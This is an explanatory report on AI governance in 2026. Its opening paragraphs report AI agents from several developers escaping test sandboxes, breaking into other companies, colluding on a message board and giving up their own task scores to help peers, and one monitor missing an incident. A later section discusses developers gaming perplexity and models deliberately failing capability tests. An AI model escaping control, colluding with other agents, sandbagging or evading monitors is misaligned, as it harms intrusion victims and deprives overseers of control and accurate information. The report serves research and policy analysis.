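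Other developers had similar failures. OpenAI disclosed in July that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment, and its agents broke into Hugging Face. In August, CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* that Meta had confirmed an incident of its own. In September, the Indian Express published *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*. Four rivals that train their models separately had the same kind of accident within months. Part of the coincidence is explained by the similar tests they were all running, but it is still discouraging for anyone counting on one company's AI to stay safe when another's fails.

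In Anthropic's four incidents, each model acted alone and made no attempt to hide what it was doing, whereas OpenAI's agents had set up a message board and helped one another. Cassel and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, which found that some agents joined the attack from "a general inclination to help their peers". They also gave up points on their own tasks to try out techniques for the others. It isn't clear whether they were being considerate or regarded the whole group as themselves. OpenAI had not authorised this cooperation, and it happened outside an experiment about cooperation.

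Anthropic found no goals in the models beyond their assigned tasks. But a balance of power also breaks down if holders attack one another by accident, and an organisation that finds an intruder in its network can't tell whether anyone ordered the attack. Petrov had independent evidence to weigh against the alarm, but the victim of an AI intrusion would have to rely largely on the owner's explanation, and the owner might not have one. Anthropic found that one type of automated monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated. The company's first search, through about 141,000 records, also missed the fourth incident. Anthropic didn't learn of that attack, which took place in January 2026, until August.

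## Whether AI can be inspected as nuclear material is

Anthropic took seven months to discover one of the break-ins by its own models, although it held all the records. Inspectors from a rival country would have less access, and the developer might be hiding something from them. The history of nuclear inspections still offers some hope that they could be useful.

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, examined how governments check three kinds of nuclear agreement: promises not to acquire the bomb, American and Soviet limits on missiles, and test bans. For each kind, the strongest system in wide use has no known major failure, although weaker predecessors missed a great deal, as in Iraq. Baker, who did most of the work as a contractor for OpenAI, concluded that checking large-scale AI training could become about as manageable as checking nuclear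 agreements. Governments would first need ways to check chips without exposing their owners' secrets, and a modest inspection scheme that they could strengthen when the political will arose. The nuclear record is limited, however, because Baker found almost no case of a state pursuing the bomb while it applied the Additional Protocol, so nobody knows how reliably the protocol would expose a secret programme.

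### What inspectors would be looking at

Each of the main things that nuclear inspectors track has a rough counterpart in AI.

| Nuclear | AI | Easier to inspect because | Harder to inspect because |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium and plutonium | Chips | Chips come in whole numbers and can carry serial numbers | They emit no radiation, and companies have already sold millions |
| Enrichment plant | Data centre | A large one uses a great deal of power | The same building does permitted and forbidden work |
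| Warhead | Model file | Software can confirm that two files are identical | Anyone who holds a file can copy it almost for free |

A plant that processes plutonium in bulk can only estimate how much it has, whereas a data centre can count its chips exactly. If a country declares a million chips but has secretly moved 10,000 of them, an inspector who asks to see 300 chips, chosen at random by serial number, has a 95 percent chance of picking at least one that is missing. The inspector would also have to test that the chips were genuine, because the country might replace the missing chips with dummies. Detecting a 1 percent shortfall matters because, by the lower of Barnett's estimates, the missing chips could be enough to train a frontier model.

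Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, doubt that controlling chips can limit AI the way controlling plutonium limits nuclear weapons. They describe the nonproliferation system as an export cartel, which works only while its members control something that nobody else can get. Smugglers already move restricted chips, Chinese companies may learn to make equivalent ones, and better algorithms reduce the number of chips a developer needs. These are good reasons to expect chip controls to weaken, though controls that lasted ten years could still be worth having.

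Data centres are harder to inspect than enrichment plants. Uranium particles stay on surfaces for years, but the only evidence left by a training run may be logs that the operator can erase. Daley places data centres between missile silos, which are large, fixed and unmistakable, and fermenters, which may be making beer, vaccines or biological weapons. A large enough data centre is as visible as a silo, but its work is as ambiguous as a fermenter's. Smaller ones are harder to spot, since ten thousand chips and their cooling draw roughly 14 megawatts, no more than some factories use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that governments would struggle to detect rogue data centres, and recommends tracking the chips instead.

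The comparison is weakest for the finished model. Under the 1987 treaty on ground-launched missiles, inspectors had to tell a banned Soviet missile, the SS-20, from a permitted one that looked much the same from outside. They measured neutrons, since the SS-20 carried three warheads and the other missile carried one. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* points out that AI has no equivalent physical measurement that experts on both sides would accept as showing what a model might do. Researchers who study the internal workings of models hope to supply one, but their methods are not yet mature enough.

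Nuclear inspectors also have a clearer threshold to check. They look for the loss of enough material for one bomb, such as 8 kg of plutonium, because even one crude bomb changes a country's strategic position. Horowitz and Kahn argue that the strategic value of AI rises gradually with performance, at least short of superintelligence. Negotiators would therefore have to choose a level of performance to limit without a similarly definite threshold to guide them.

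### What 43 studies take from the nuclear case

Hatz found that researchers use the nuclear analogy for several purposes that don't depend on the two technologies being alike. She sorted the 43 works in her review into four groups, which deal with the early years of the bomb, rivalry between states, international institutions, and safety regulation within a country. Some researchers borrow concepts, as Hendrycks and colleagues did when they adapted mutual assured destruction into a theory about sabotage. Others look for warnings. The philosopher Toby Ord studied the secrecy of the Manhattan Project, which Soviet spies penetrated, and concluded that AI developers should not put off safety research until just before a breakthrough, because their secrets would leak and rivals would stay close behind.

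Hatz also thinks history makes bold proposals easier to discuss. Governments seriously considered handing atomic energy to an international authority in 1946, so an international monopoly on advanced chips is at least not unthinkable. Works on domestic regulation draw more practical lessons. One adopts the reactor-licensing rule that a developer must show its risks are below a set level, so the regulator does not have to prove they are above it.

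Her finding probably makes the analogy look somewhat better than it is, because she included only works that set out to draw lessons from the nuclear case and engaged with it in some depth. That left out people who had dismissed the comparison in a paragraph. Still, the nuclear case can be useful as a warning even when it is not useful as a template, and she treats the long debate over an "IAEA for AI" as an example.

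Like Guterres and Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has pointed to the IAEA as a model. Many of the works Hatz reviewed are sceptical. They note that the IAEA has trouble enforcing its own rules, that software is harder to monitor than uranium, and that AI changes faster than institutions do. They add that private companies lead the field and that no event like Hiroshima has persuaded governments to agree on the danger.

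The Non-Proliferation Treaty exempts the five recognised nuclear powers from inspection, so an AI agency that copied the IAEA exactly would exempt the United States and China, which are already ahead in AI. Such an agency would suit a world in which a few countries kept the most powerful systems and the rest gave them up in return for access. If the aim is for the United States and China to check each other, the missile treaties are a better precedent.

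Some proposals accept the inequality and try to make it tolerable. Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", as Hatz describes it, would have member states regulate their own frontier developers, share the benefits of AI widely and jointly withhold chips from countries that don't join. Emery-Xu and colleagues' "NPT+" would let advanced AI spread to a limited extent, with norms on its use. Horowitz and Kahn would rather build on bodies that set standards, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization. That is sensible for most uses of AI, but aviation regulators mostly deal with airlines that want their aircraft to be safe, and they have little experience of finding aircraft that a government has hidden.

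### Methods and how far they have got

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors must check that owners are using their declared chips as they say they are, and that nobody is using undeclared ones.

A registry of chips would help with both. Baker's 2023 study describes how one might work:

1. States give every advanced AI chip a unique identifier, and report where the chips and the machines that make them are.
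2. Owners keep the chips in factories, warehouses or data centres, apart from short periods in transit.
3. Instruments on the chipmaking machines record output, while monitors watch the factory exits for undeclared shipments.
4. Inspectors visit the declared sites to confirm that the chips are there and that nobody has tampered with them.

Most of this has a nuclear precedent, and Baker roughly estimates that the inspections would cost about the same as nuclear safeguards or less. But the scheme exists only as a design. Chips sold before it began would be a gap in its coverage, though the gap would shrink over time. If the world's computing capacity keeps doubling every nine months, those chips would make up only about 6 percent of the total after three years. The gap would close more slowly than that figure suggests, because better algorithms would make the older chips more useful for training.

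Satellites can find large data centres and their power supplies, but Baker and colleagues treat satellite images as a supplement to stronger methods. Power meters inside a data centre could show more. Suppose the readings indicate that 10,000 chips ran at full power for 30 days, or 7.2 million chip-hours. The operator declares 5 million for training a permitted model and 1.5 million for serving customers. That leaves 700,000 chip-hours unexplained, which on current chips could supply about 10²⁴ operations (single additions or multiplications) of undeclared training. However, it is hard to know how much computing a given amount of power should yield, and Baker and colleagues list this as an open research problem.

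Inspectors could learn more from records of training runs. A developer would save copies of the model at intervals, along with the code and data used between them. Inspectors would choose some of those intervals, repeat the training on a separate computer that both sides trusted, and check whether they got the same result. A dishonest developer might design code or data to fool this test, and researchers cannot yet reliably detect this. Inspections would also need to protect the developer's secrets. Lawfare describes cryptographic methods that let one party run an agreed program on its private data and prove that the result is genuine without showing the data. Such a proof covers only the data that the party has put in, so it would not reveal a second model in another building.

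*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes hardware that could enforce limits as well as report on them. Each AI chip would sit in a sealed enclosure with a second processor that monitored all data going in and out. This processor could certify that a model took less than an agreed amount of compute to train, without revealing the exact amount. It could also block forbidden jobs. Opening the enclosure would erase the secret keys that make the processor's reports credible, and might also blow microscopic fuses to ruin the chip. Owners might have to install an update about every three months to keep the chip working, which would let governments revise the rules.

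Some of the technology the scheme needs is already on sale. Many AI chips offer confidential computing, which protects data while the chip works on it. In April 2025, however, the available versions did not cover jobs that spanned several chips, as all frontier training does. An enclosure that could resist a determined government would be much harder to build. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of the scheme is feasible, but they expect early versions to compromise on security.

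Whoever writes the rules for such chips could also shut down a rival's AI. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a group of states might have to agree on any change to the rules. The same hardware could instead support a balance of power. A leading state could install its best model on another state's sealed chips, letting that state use the model indefinitely but not copy it or remove its safeguards. The two states would be more equal, but only because both had accepted control over their hardware.

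The methods closest to ready rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and espionage. Nuclear inspectors use these as well. Baker found that the IAEA had investigated secret nuclear sites in four countries, and that in three of them (Syria, North Korea and Iran) it did so mainly or entirely because of tips from intelligence agencies. The fourth was Iraq after its defeat in 1991. How well informants would work for AI depends on how many people have to know about a violation, and that number is likely to fall as AI does more of the research.

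Baker and colleagues outlined a plausible answer to every problem they identified, but they expected that the chip and sensor methods would remain possible to evade until much more research was done. That still seemed true in August 2026, when Daley wrote that a recent method for limiting what monitors learn had worked on six narrow tasks. Whether it would work across a whole treaty, against a state trying to defeat it, was conjecture. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* adds that very capable AI might help a cheat to defeat the monitors, and the break-ins of 2026 make that risk harder to dismiss. According to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, leading figures from all the major developers asked the US government in July 2026 to support work on verification.

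### A limit that has to keep falling

Even perfect monitoring would be of little use if the limit it enforced became obsolete. In 2023 the Biden administration told developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, a rule that President Trump later revoked. Suppose a treaty adopts the same figure as a ceiling, because a model trained with that much compute could do something dangerous. As algorithms improve, developers can reach the same ability with less compute. If the compute needed halves every h months, the ceiling must fall to 10²⁶ × 2^(−t/h) after t months to keep that ability out of reach.

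The table applies this to a halving time of eight months and to the low and high rates that Barnett cites.

| Compute needed falls each year by a factor of | Halving time | Ceiling after two years | Ceiling after four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 | 8 months | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.6 × 10²⁴ |
| 3 | 7.6 months | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.2 × 10²⁴ |
| 60 | 2 months | 2.8 × 10²² | 7.7 × 10¹⁸ |

A chip such as Nvidia's H100 does roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training, so a run of 10²⁶ operations would occupy 29,000 of them for about 100 days, which inspectors could hardly miss. Four years later, 1,000 chips could do the equivalent in five weeks at the low rate of progress, and a single chip could do it in an afternoon at the high rate. The high rate probably couldn't continue for four years, but even the low rate is a problem, because Baker and colleagues designed their methods for activity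 that uses thousands of chips for several months. If that means at least 2,000 chips for three months, the dangerous run would fall below that threshold in about two and a half years at the low rate.

A falling ceiling also makes small errors more serious. In the data centre example, the 10²⁴ operations missing from one month's accounts are 1 percent of the original ceiling but would be most of the ceiling four years later. Inspectors would need better accounts from more places, eventually including universities and small companies that the ceiling was not meant to cover. A ceiling on compute is therefore better at delaying a capability than at preventing it, and its value depends on what governments do with the delay.

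Daley adds that training compute alone no longer determines a model's abilities. Models can gain new ones by reasoning for longer when they answer, without a new training run.

### Limiting ability instead

An alternative is to limit what models can do, regardless of how much compute it takes to make them. On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). The limits would change over time, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. They suggested using perplexity as the measure, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

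Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, with lower scores being better. At each point in a passage, the model assigns a probability to every word that might come next. If it assigns probabilities p₁ to p_N to the N words that actually appear, its perplexity is (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N). For four words with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, the product is 1/256 and the perplexity is 4, the same as if each word had been one of four equally likely options. The measure takes little computation, needs no human graders and works on any text the model has not seen, so inspectors could use a new passage for every test.

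Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game, and that using it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful results).

His objections are strong. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at long tasks without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so a company that had reached the limit could keep improving its models that way. A developer could also easily game the measure by halving every probability its model gives and spreading the remaining half evenly over the vocabulary. This would raise a perplexity of 4 to almost 8 without changing the word the model ranks first at each point. Inspectors might notice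 something so crude, but probably not every subtler version. Prediction is also not a natural measure of superhuman ability, since language models overtook people at it years ago.

Replacing perplexity with a broad set of tests would answer the first objection better than the second. Companies normally want high scores, but under a limit on ability they would have reason to make a model look weak. Petrie and colleagues call it a very difficult open problem to design tests that a developer can't train its model to fail on purpose. Compute is a poor guide to danger and ability is a much better one, but inspectors can measure compute fairly well, whereas a developer can disguise its model's ability.

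### The case against an AI treaty

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, think that the United States should not attempt an agreement at all. Michaela Dodge works at the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several chip companies. They argue as follows:

1. The United States and China want incompatible world orders, and AI is a means of deciding which one prevails.
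2. American law would make American companies obey a treaty, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not.
3. China is behind, so a slowdown that bound only its rival would help it to catch up.
4. Inspectors couldn't prove the cheating, because the same model can write a legal brief in the morning and a phishing campaign at noon, with no visible change.

They would instead deny China and its allies chips, chipmaking tools, cloud services, software and talent.

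The fourth step is the weakest. It shows that inspectors can't police how people use a model, but most proposals would have them monitor large training runs. A note at the end of the article says that Claude wrote most of the section containing this step, though that doesn't make it wrong. Dodge and Hochberg also write that computing time is not amenable to inspections or ceilings, yet they want strict controls on cloud access and on chips that are already "in the wild". Both kinds of control would require officials to know who has the chips and what they are doing with them. A registry would therefore help to enforce their own policy, and the smuggling cases they cite are evidence that enforcement badly needs to improve.

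Their political argument is stronger. They point out that the powers that signed the Versailles Treaty knew Germany was violating it and did nothing, a failure that better sensors would not have prevented. A leader that expects to stay ahead also has little reason to accept a ceiling. Daley doesn't mention their article, but he concedes much of this. He says verification can't create a common interest in restraint. He considers a smaller bargain with no ceiling, in which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and let each other monitor them. Each side would give up some secrecy in return for warning of what the other was doing. He thinks this is plausible only if neither side expects a small lead to become permanent.

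Daley describes a loop that could defeat even that bargain. Monitors who can tell whether a training run was declared may also learn how fast a country can mobilise its chips. The inspected country fears this and restricts what they see. Less access leaves more doubt about compliance, and opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which revive the fear of spying. Better technology may not break the loop, because AI that detects more cheating can also extract more secrets from the same data. Politicians would have to decide how much doubt to accept, as they did in the test-ban talks of 1963.

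Daley recommends that both countries test monitoring methods together before they take up negotiating positions. An international group of scientists spent two decades doing this for the ban on nuclear tests. AI would need much shorter cycles of testing and revision. Panda and his co-author James McKeon, who both come from nuclear policy, urge researchers to prepare now, even if a deal looks unlikely. They warn against planning around the worst case. No nuclear treaty ever signed would have met a demand for certainty. They also observe that the main obstacles to nuclear verification have been political.

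The most promising first steps are probably measures that require little of either side. Nuclear safeguards also began small, with a few research reactors, and grew to cover whole national industries. *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) sets out to measure how intensive verification is in arms control and to draw lessons for AI. Such a measure could help negotiators compare a modest scheme with a demanding one.

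Domestic regulation may be more urgent than diplomacy, however. Shaw, Herzog and Potter observe in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (2026) that frontier AI companies can change global security faster than governments can write rules. LaRoche and Panda argue in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (2026) that governing AI at home is both harder and more pressing than building international frameworks. The nuclear precedent supports starting at home, because every safeguards declaration begins with plants that report to their own government. A government that doesn't know what its companies are training, or how many chips they own, can't make a reliable declaration to a foreign inspector.

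## The 2026 disputes over who controls frontier AI

Before 2026 there was little evidence about what happens when a leading AI company and its own government want different things from the same model. The dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War (the Pentagon) provided some. It began as a disagreement over a contract, but by autumn the government had labelled Anthropic a national security risk, and two federal courts had reached opposite results on whether the government was entitled to do so.

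### Two refused uses

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Anthropic's model, Claude, in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued on 27 August in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the most detailed public history of what followed. By January 2026 Anthropic's rules let military customers use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited its use for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

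In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on a new internal platform, on the condition that Anthropic drop its restrictions and agree to "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. If he is right about the law, a promise to use Claude only lawfully would not rule out the surveillance he feared.

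Anthropic had no technical way to enforce the two limits, because it can't see what the military asks Claude to do and can't alter or switch off a model once the military has it. But Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, recalled Anthropic's leaders saying in December that the department would have to call them in real time to get permission for an exception. If they did say that, the Pentagon had some reason to worry about a company veto over its operations.

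Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said many other Pentagon vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of military work, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Judge Lin later observed that the two threats were contradictory, since the first treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second as essential.

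Anthropic refused on 26 February, and Amodei offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and others. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to defence.

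OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours. In a memo to his staff that later leaked, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" that OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on as "safety theater".

### Two statutes and two courts

Hegseth's formal determination, dated 3 March, relied on two statutes that let the Pentagon exclude a supplier that might compromise its computer systems. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026), no American company had received such a designation before. Lawfare found only one earlier publicly reported use of either statute. Anthropic had to sue in two courts because Congress sent challenges under the newer statute straight to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

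| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might create the risk | An adversary | Any person |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system or otherwise subvert it | Sabotage a product or otherwise manipulate it |
| Court | Federal trial court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit |
| Emergency request | Granted, 26 March | Refused, 8 April |
| Final ruling | Unlawful, 27 August | Lawful by two votes to one, 25 September |

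The emergency rulings freed Anthropic from one designation but left the other in force. When the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the second, it weighed a limited financial loss to one company against the prospect of judges managing how the Pentagon obtained AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

### Why Anthropic won in San Francisco

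Judge Lin found that the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for criticising it, which the First Amendment forbids, though she accepted that the Pentagon can choose any AI supplier it likes. Michael's four-page memorandum justifying the designation cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and Hegseth accused the company of arrogance in his announcement. The Pentagon also had not behaved as though it feared sabotage. On 4 March, the day after the formal determination, Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

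Lin also held that the government should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to reply before acting. In her reading, section 3252 deals with covert sabotage, so it doesn't apply to a supplier that openly insists on its contract terms. The Pentagon had also skipped required steps. The statute requires the secretary to determine that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and nothing in the record showed that he had considered any. Pentagon regulations call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time, provided it instead.

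The government's explanation changed during the case. On 17 March, Michael warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off during a military operation. A week later, after Anthropic explained that it couldn't reach models on military systems, he discussed only the possibility that a future version might contain something harmful. The government eventually conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

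It also conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to order contractors to cut all ties with Anthropic. Government lawyers had already said in court that contractors could keep using Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. Although officials could not defend Hegseth's order in court, it still put heavy pressure on Anthropic. In the 27 days between his announcement and Lin's first order, more than a hundred business customers contacted the company with doubts about working with it. Anthropic estimated that the measures, if they stood, could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

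### Why it lost in Washington

In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), a D.C. Circuit majority of Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao found ample support for the Pentagon's view that Claude posed a risk. Anthropic admits that it trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and such refusals had already stopped work that government users wanted done. The opinion also mentions a dispute over whether Anthropic's terms allowed the use of Claude in a military operation abroad. Judge Lin had given this incident little weight because Amodei had told the Pentagon he did not object to that use.

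Much of the case depended on the meaning of "manipulate". Katsas and Rao took it to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, whatever the motive. They concluded that the statute covers "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) reports. CCIA, a trade association of technology companies, had joined a brief supporting Anthropic.

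The majority thought it didn't matter that Anthropic had no remote off switch, because the company could put new restrictions into each new version of Claude and the Pentagon could not keep using an old version forever. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority also considered the lack of notice. It thought an earlier chance to reply would have made no difference, because Anthropic had not changed its mind when it replied to the evidence the Pentagon sent on 19 March.

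Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Because "manipulate" follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function" in the statute, she inferred that Congress meant hostile acts carried out by deception. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between accepting the secretary's terms and risking a designation.

Her warning is persuasive because every leading developer trains its models to refuse some requests. If being able to do so makes a company a supply-chain risk, the statute covers all of them, and the secretary decides which to designate. The judges' questions at the May hearing also supported her warning. Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, and that description applies equally to competitors' models. The government's lawyer said the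 main issue was trust and predicted that Anthropic would add new red lines, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

The majority does have a good argument from the text. The 2018 statute says "any person" and "manipulate" where the older one said "an adversary" and "subvert", and judges usually assume that different words have different meanings. An army also has reason to avoid software that may refuse an order, but the Pentagon could have stopped buying Claude without a designation. The government replied that Claude would have remained in other contractors' products. Judge Lin thought that ordinary procurement rules appeared to cover subcontractors too.

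The courts' readings of the statutes are compatible, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower statute. The courts disagree about the government's motive. Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic's speech, whereas the D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term. Michael's memorandum contains evidence for both conclusions, since he lists the contract terms first and then complains about the press.

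Neither ruling has ended the dispute. On 13 October, Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, arguing that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). As of 20 November, the court had not decided whether to do so. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought the full court probably would, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported in August that the government was expected to appeal against Lin's ruling. The designation under the 2018 Act remains in force.

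### Who had leverage

Competition weakened Anthropic more than it weakened the government. By June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements for Claude, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). Dwarkesh predicted this, arguing that a government needs only one willing vendor. He also signed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit. Some OpenAI and Google employees filed another, but as individuals, so their brief did not limit what their employers could sell.

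Changing suppliers still took months. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days, by 1 September. On 11 September, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the migration was nearly finished. Lin's injunction may have slowed the process. A government that depends on a company's model can therefore replace it within months if rivals have something similar.

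Anthropic's best leverage was Claude Mythos Preview, a model that others wanted. After the company announced it in April, senior White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together, and news reports said the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using the model. Lin cited this as further evidence that the government did not really see the company as a saboteur. Such leverage is temporary, because OpenAI released a model with comparable hacking skills the same month.

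Public opinion seems to have had little effect. The YouGov/Economist poll that Wiblin cites favored Anthropic, but the Pentagon did not soften its terms. A poll on the general principle also can't show what people would think of a company refusing a particular request in wartime.

The courts restrained the government more than public opinion or rival companies did, but only partly. Lin stopped the government from extending a contract dispute to every agency and to companies that had nothing to do with the military. She did not require the Pentagon to buy Claude or accept the two limits, and Anthropic had not asked her to. A company can therefore win in court and still have no influence over how the military uses AI, because the military will get it from another company.

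The judges did not divide strictly by the party of the president who appointed them. Trump appointed Katsas and Rao, as Bloomberg Government notes, and Biden appointed Lin. But George H. W. Bush, also a Republican, appointed Henderson, who dissented in Anthropic's favour.

### The steel seizure of 1952

The leading American case on whether a president can take control of private industry is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. In April 1952, during the Korean War, steelworkers were about to strike. President Truman believed a stoppage would endanger the troops, so he ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. He told Congress about the seizure and said it could overrule him, but Congress did not act. The companies sued, and on 2 June the Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three. He gave the mills back, and the workers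 went on strike for 53 days.

Justice Hugo Black, writing for the Court, reasoned that a president's power to issue an order must come from a statute or the Constitution. No statute authorised this seizure, and being commander in chief did not entitle Truman to take over factories at home to settle a labour dispute. In 1947 Congress had considered letting presidents seize plants in such disputes and decided against it.

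Later courts have relied more on a separate opinion by Justice Robert Jackson, who described three situations:

1. If Congress has authorised the president's action, his power is at its greatest, because he has his own powers and everything that Congress can delegate.
2. If Congress has neither authorised nor forbidden it, he and Congress may share the power, and the outcome is likely to depend on the circumstances.
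3. If his action goes against the will of Congress, his power is at its lowest, and he can rely only on powers that Congress cannot take away.

Jackson put the steel seizure in the third group. A president who took over an AI company's data centres without a statute would be in the second or third. But *Youngstown* limits presidents acting alone, and would be little obstacle if Congress approved public control of AI. Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act was an attempt to put the government's action in the first group. That Act lets the president require companies to put defence orders ahead of others. Courts have not decided whether he could use it to make a company remove limits on a model or train a new version without them.

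Anthropic relied on *Youngstown* to argue that Trump had no power to order every agency to stop using its products. Judge Lin rejected the argument, the only one of Anthropic's claims to fail entirely. The Supreme Court had held in 1994 that a president who goes beyond a statute does not automatically violate the Constitution, and Anthropic had not shown that Trump lacked any constitutional authority over what agencies use. Truman had taken the steel companies' property in 1952, while Trump withheld the government's business. *Youngstown* protects companies quite well against seizure but much less well against the loss of government business, which could also ruin a company that depends on it.

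The 1952 case did help Anthropic with the remedy. The steel companies sued Sawyer, who was carrying out Truman's order, rather than Truman himself, so the courts could stop Sawyer without ordering the president to do anything. Lin used the same method to stop agencies from enforcing Trump's directive.

### Licensing without a licensing law

In June 2026 the government moved from deciding what it would buy to influencing what companies could release. A new executive order called for a "voluntary framework" under which developers would give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it does not create a licensing requirement. But on 12 June, three days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, the Commerce Department used export controls to force the company to withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned on 1 July. OpenAI initially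 limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) recounts these events and concludes that the country now has a licensing system in practice.

No rule requires an American developer to get a licence before releasing a model, but a developer that releases one against the government's wishes now knows that the government may take it off the market. If the threat is credible, companies will ask for permission first. OpenAI's decision to limit GPT-5.6 is some evidence that they do, though the company may also have shared the government's concerns.

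A rough calculation suggests why an open-ended threat is more effective than the June withdrawal alone. Suppose a company can either wait 30 days for the government to finish testing or release its model at once with a 10 percent chance of having to withdraw it. If it expected a withdrawal to last 19 days, as in June, it would lose about two days of sales on average by releasing at once, so it would not wait. It would wait only if it expected a withdrawal of more than 300 days. But there is no published limit on how long the government might keep a model off the market, and officials can also threaten the company's contracts.

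Reactor licensing is slow and often unpopular, but an applicant can find out what the standards are and challenge a refusal. The voluntary framework offers developers and the public much less. In November, The Information reported that officials would not release details of how the system worked (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, 2026). Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the government applies the same tests to every company, which is a particular problem because one of the companies is suing it.

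Courts also have less power to intervene over export controls. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, which Lin used to strike down the section 3252 designation. A company could still argue that officials had violated the Constitution or exceeded the statute, for example by disputing whether selling access to a model that stays on American servers counts as an export. But the government would claim, in Jackson's terms, to be acting with the approval of Congress.

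The June order is the clearest example in 2026 of a state restraining a frontier developer. It shows that a government can act within days, but it is much weaker evidence that a government can act fairly. Amodei has said he would let the government block a dangerous release on a short list of grounds. A statute could set out those grounds, a deadline for each decision, and a right of appeal. The improvised system gives the government a similar power without any of these safeguards.

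### The European route

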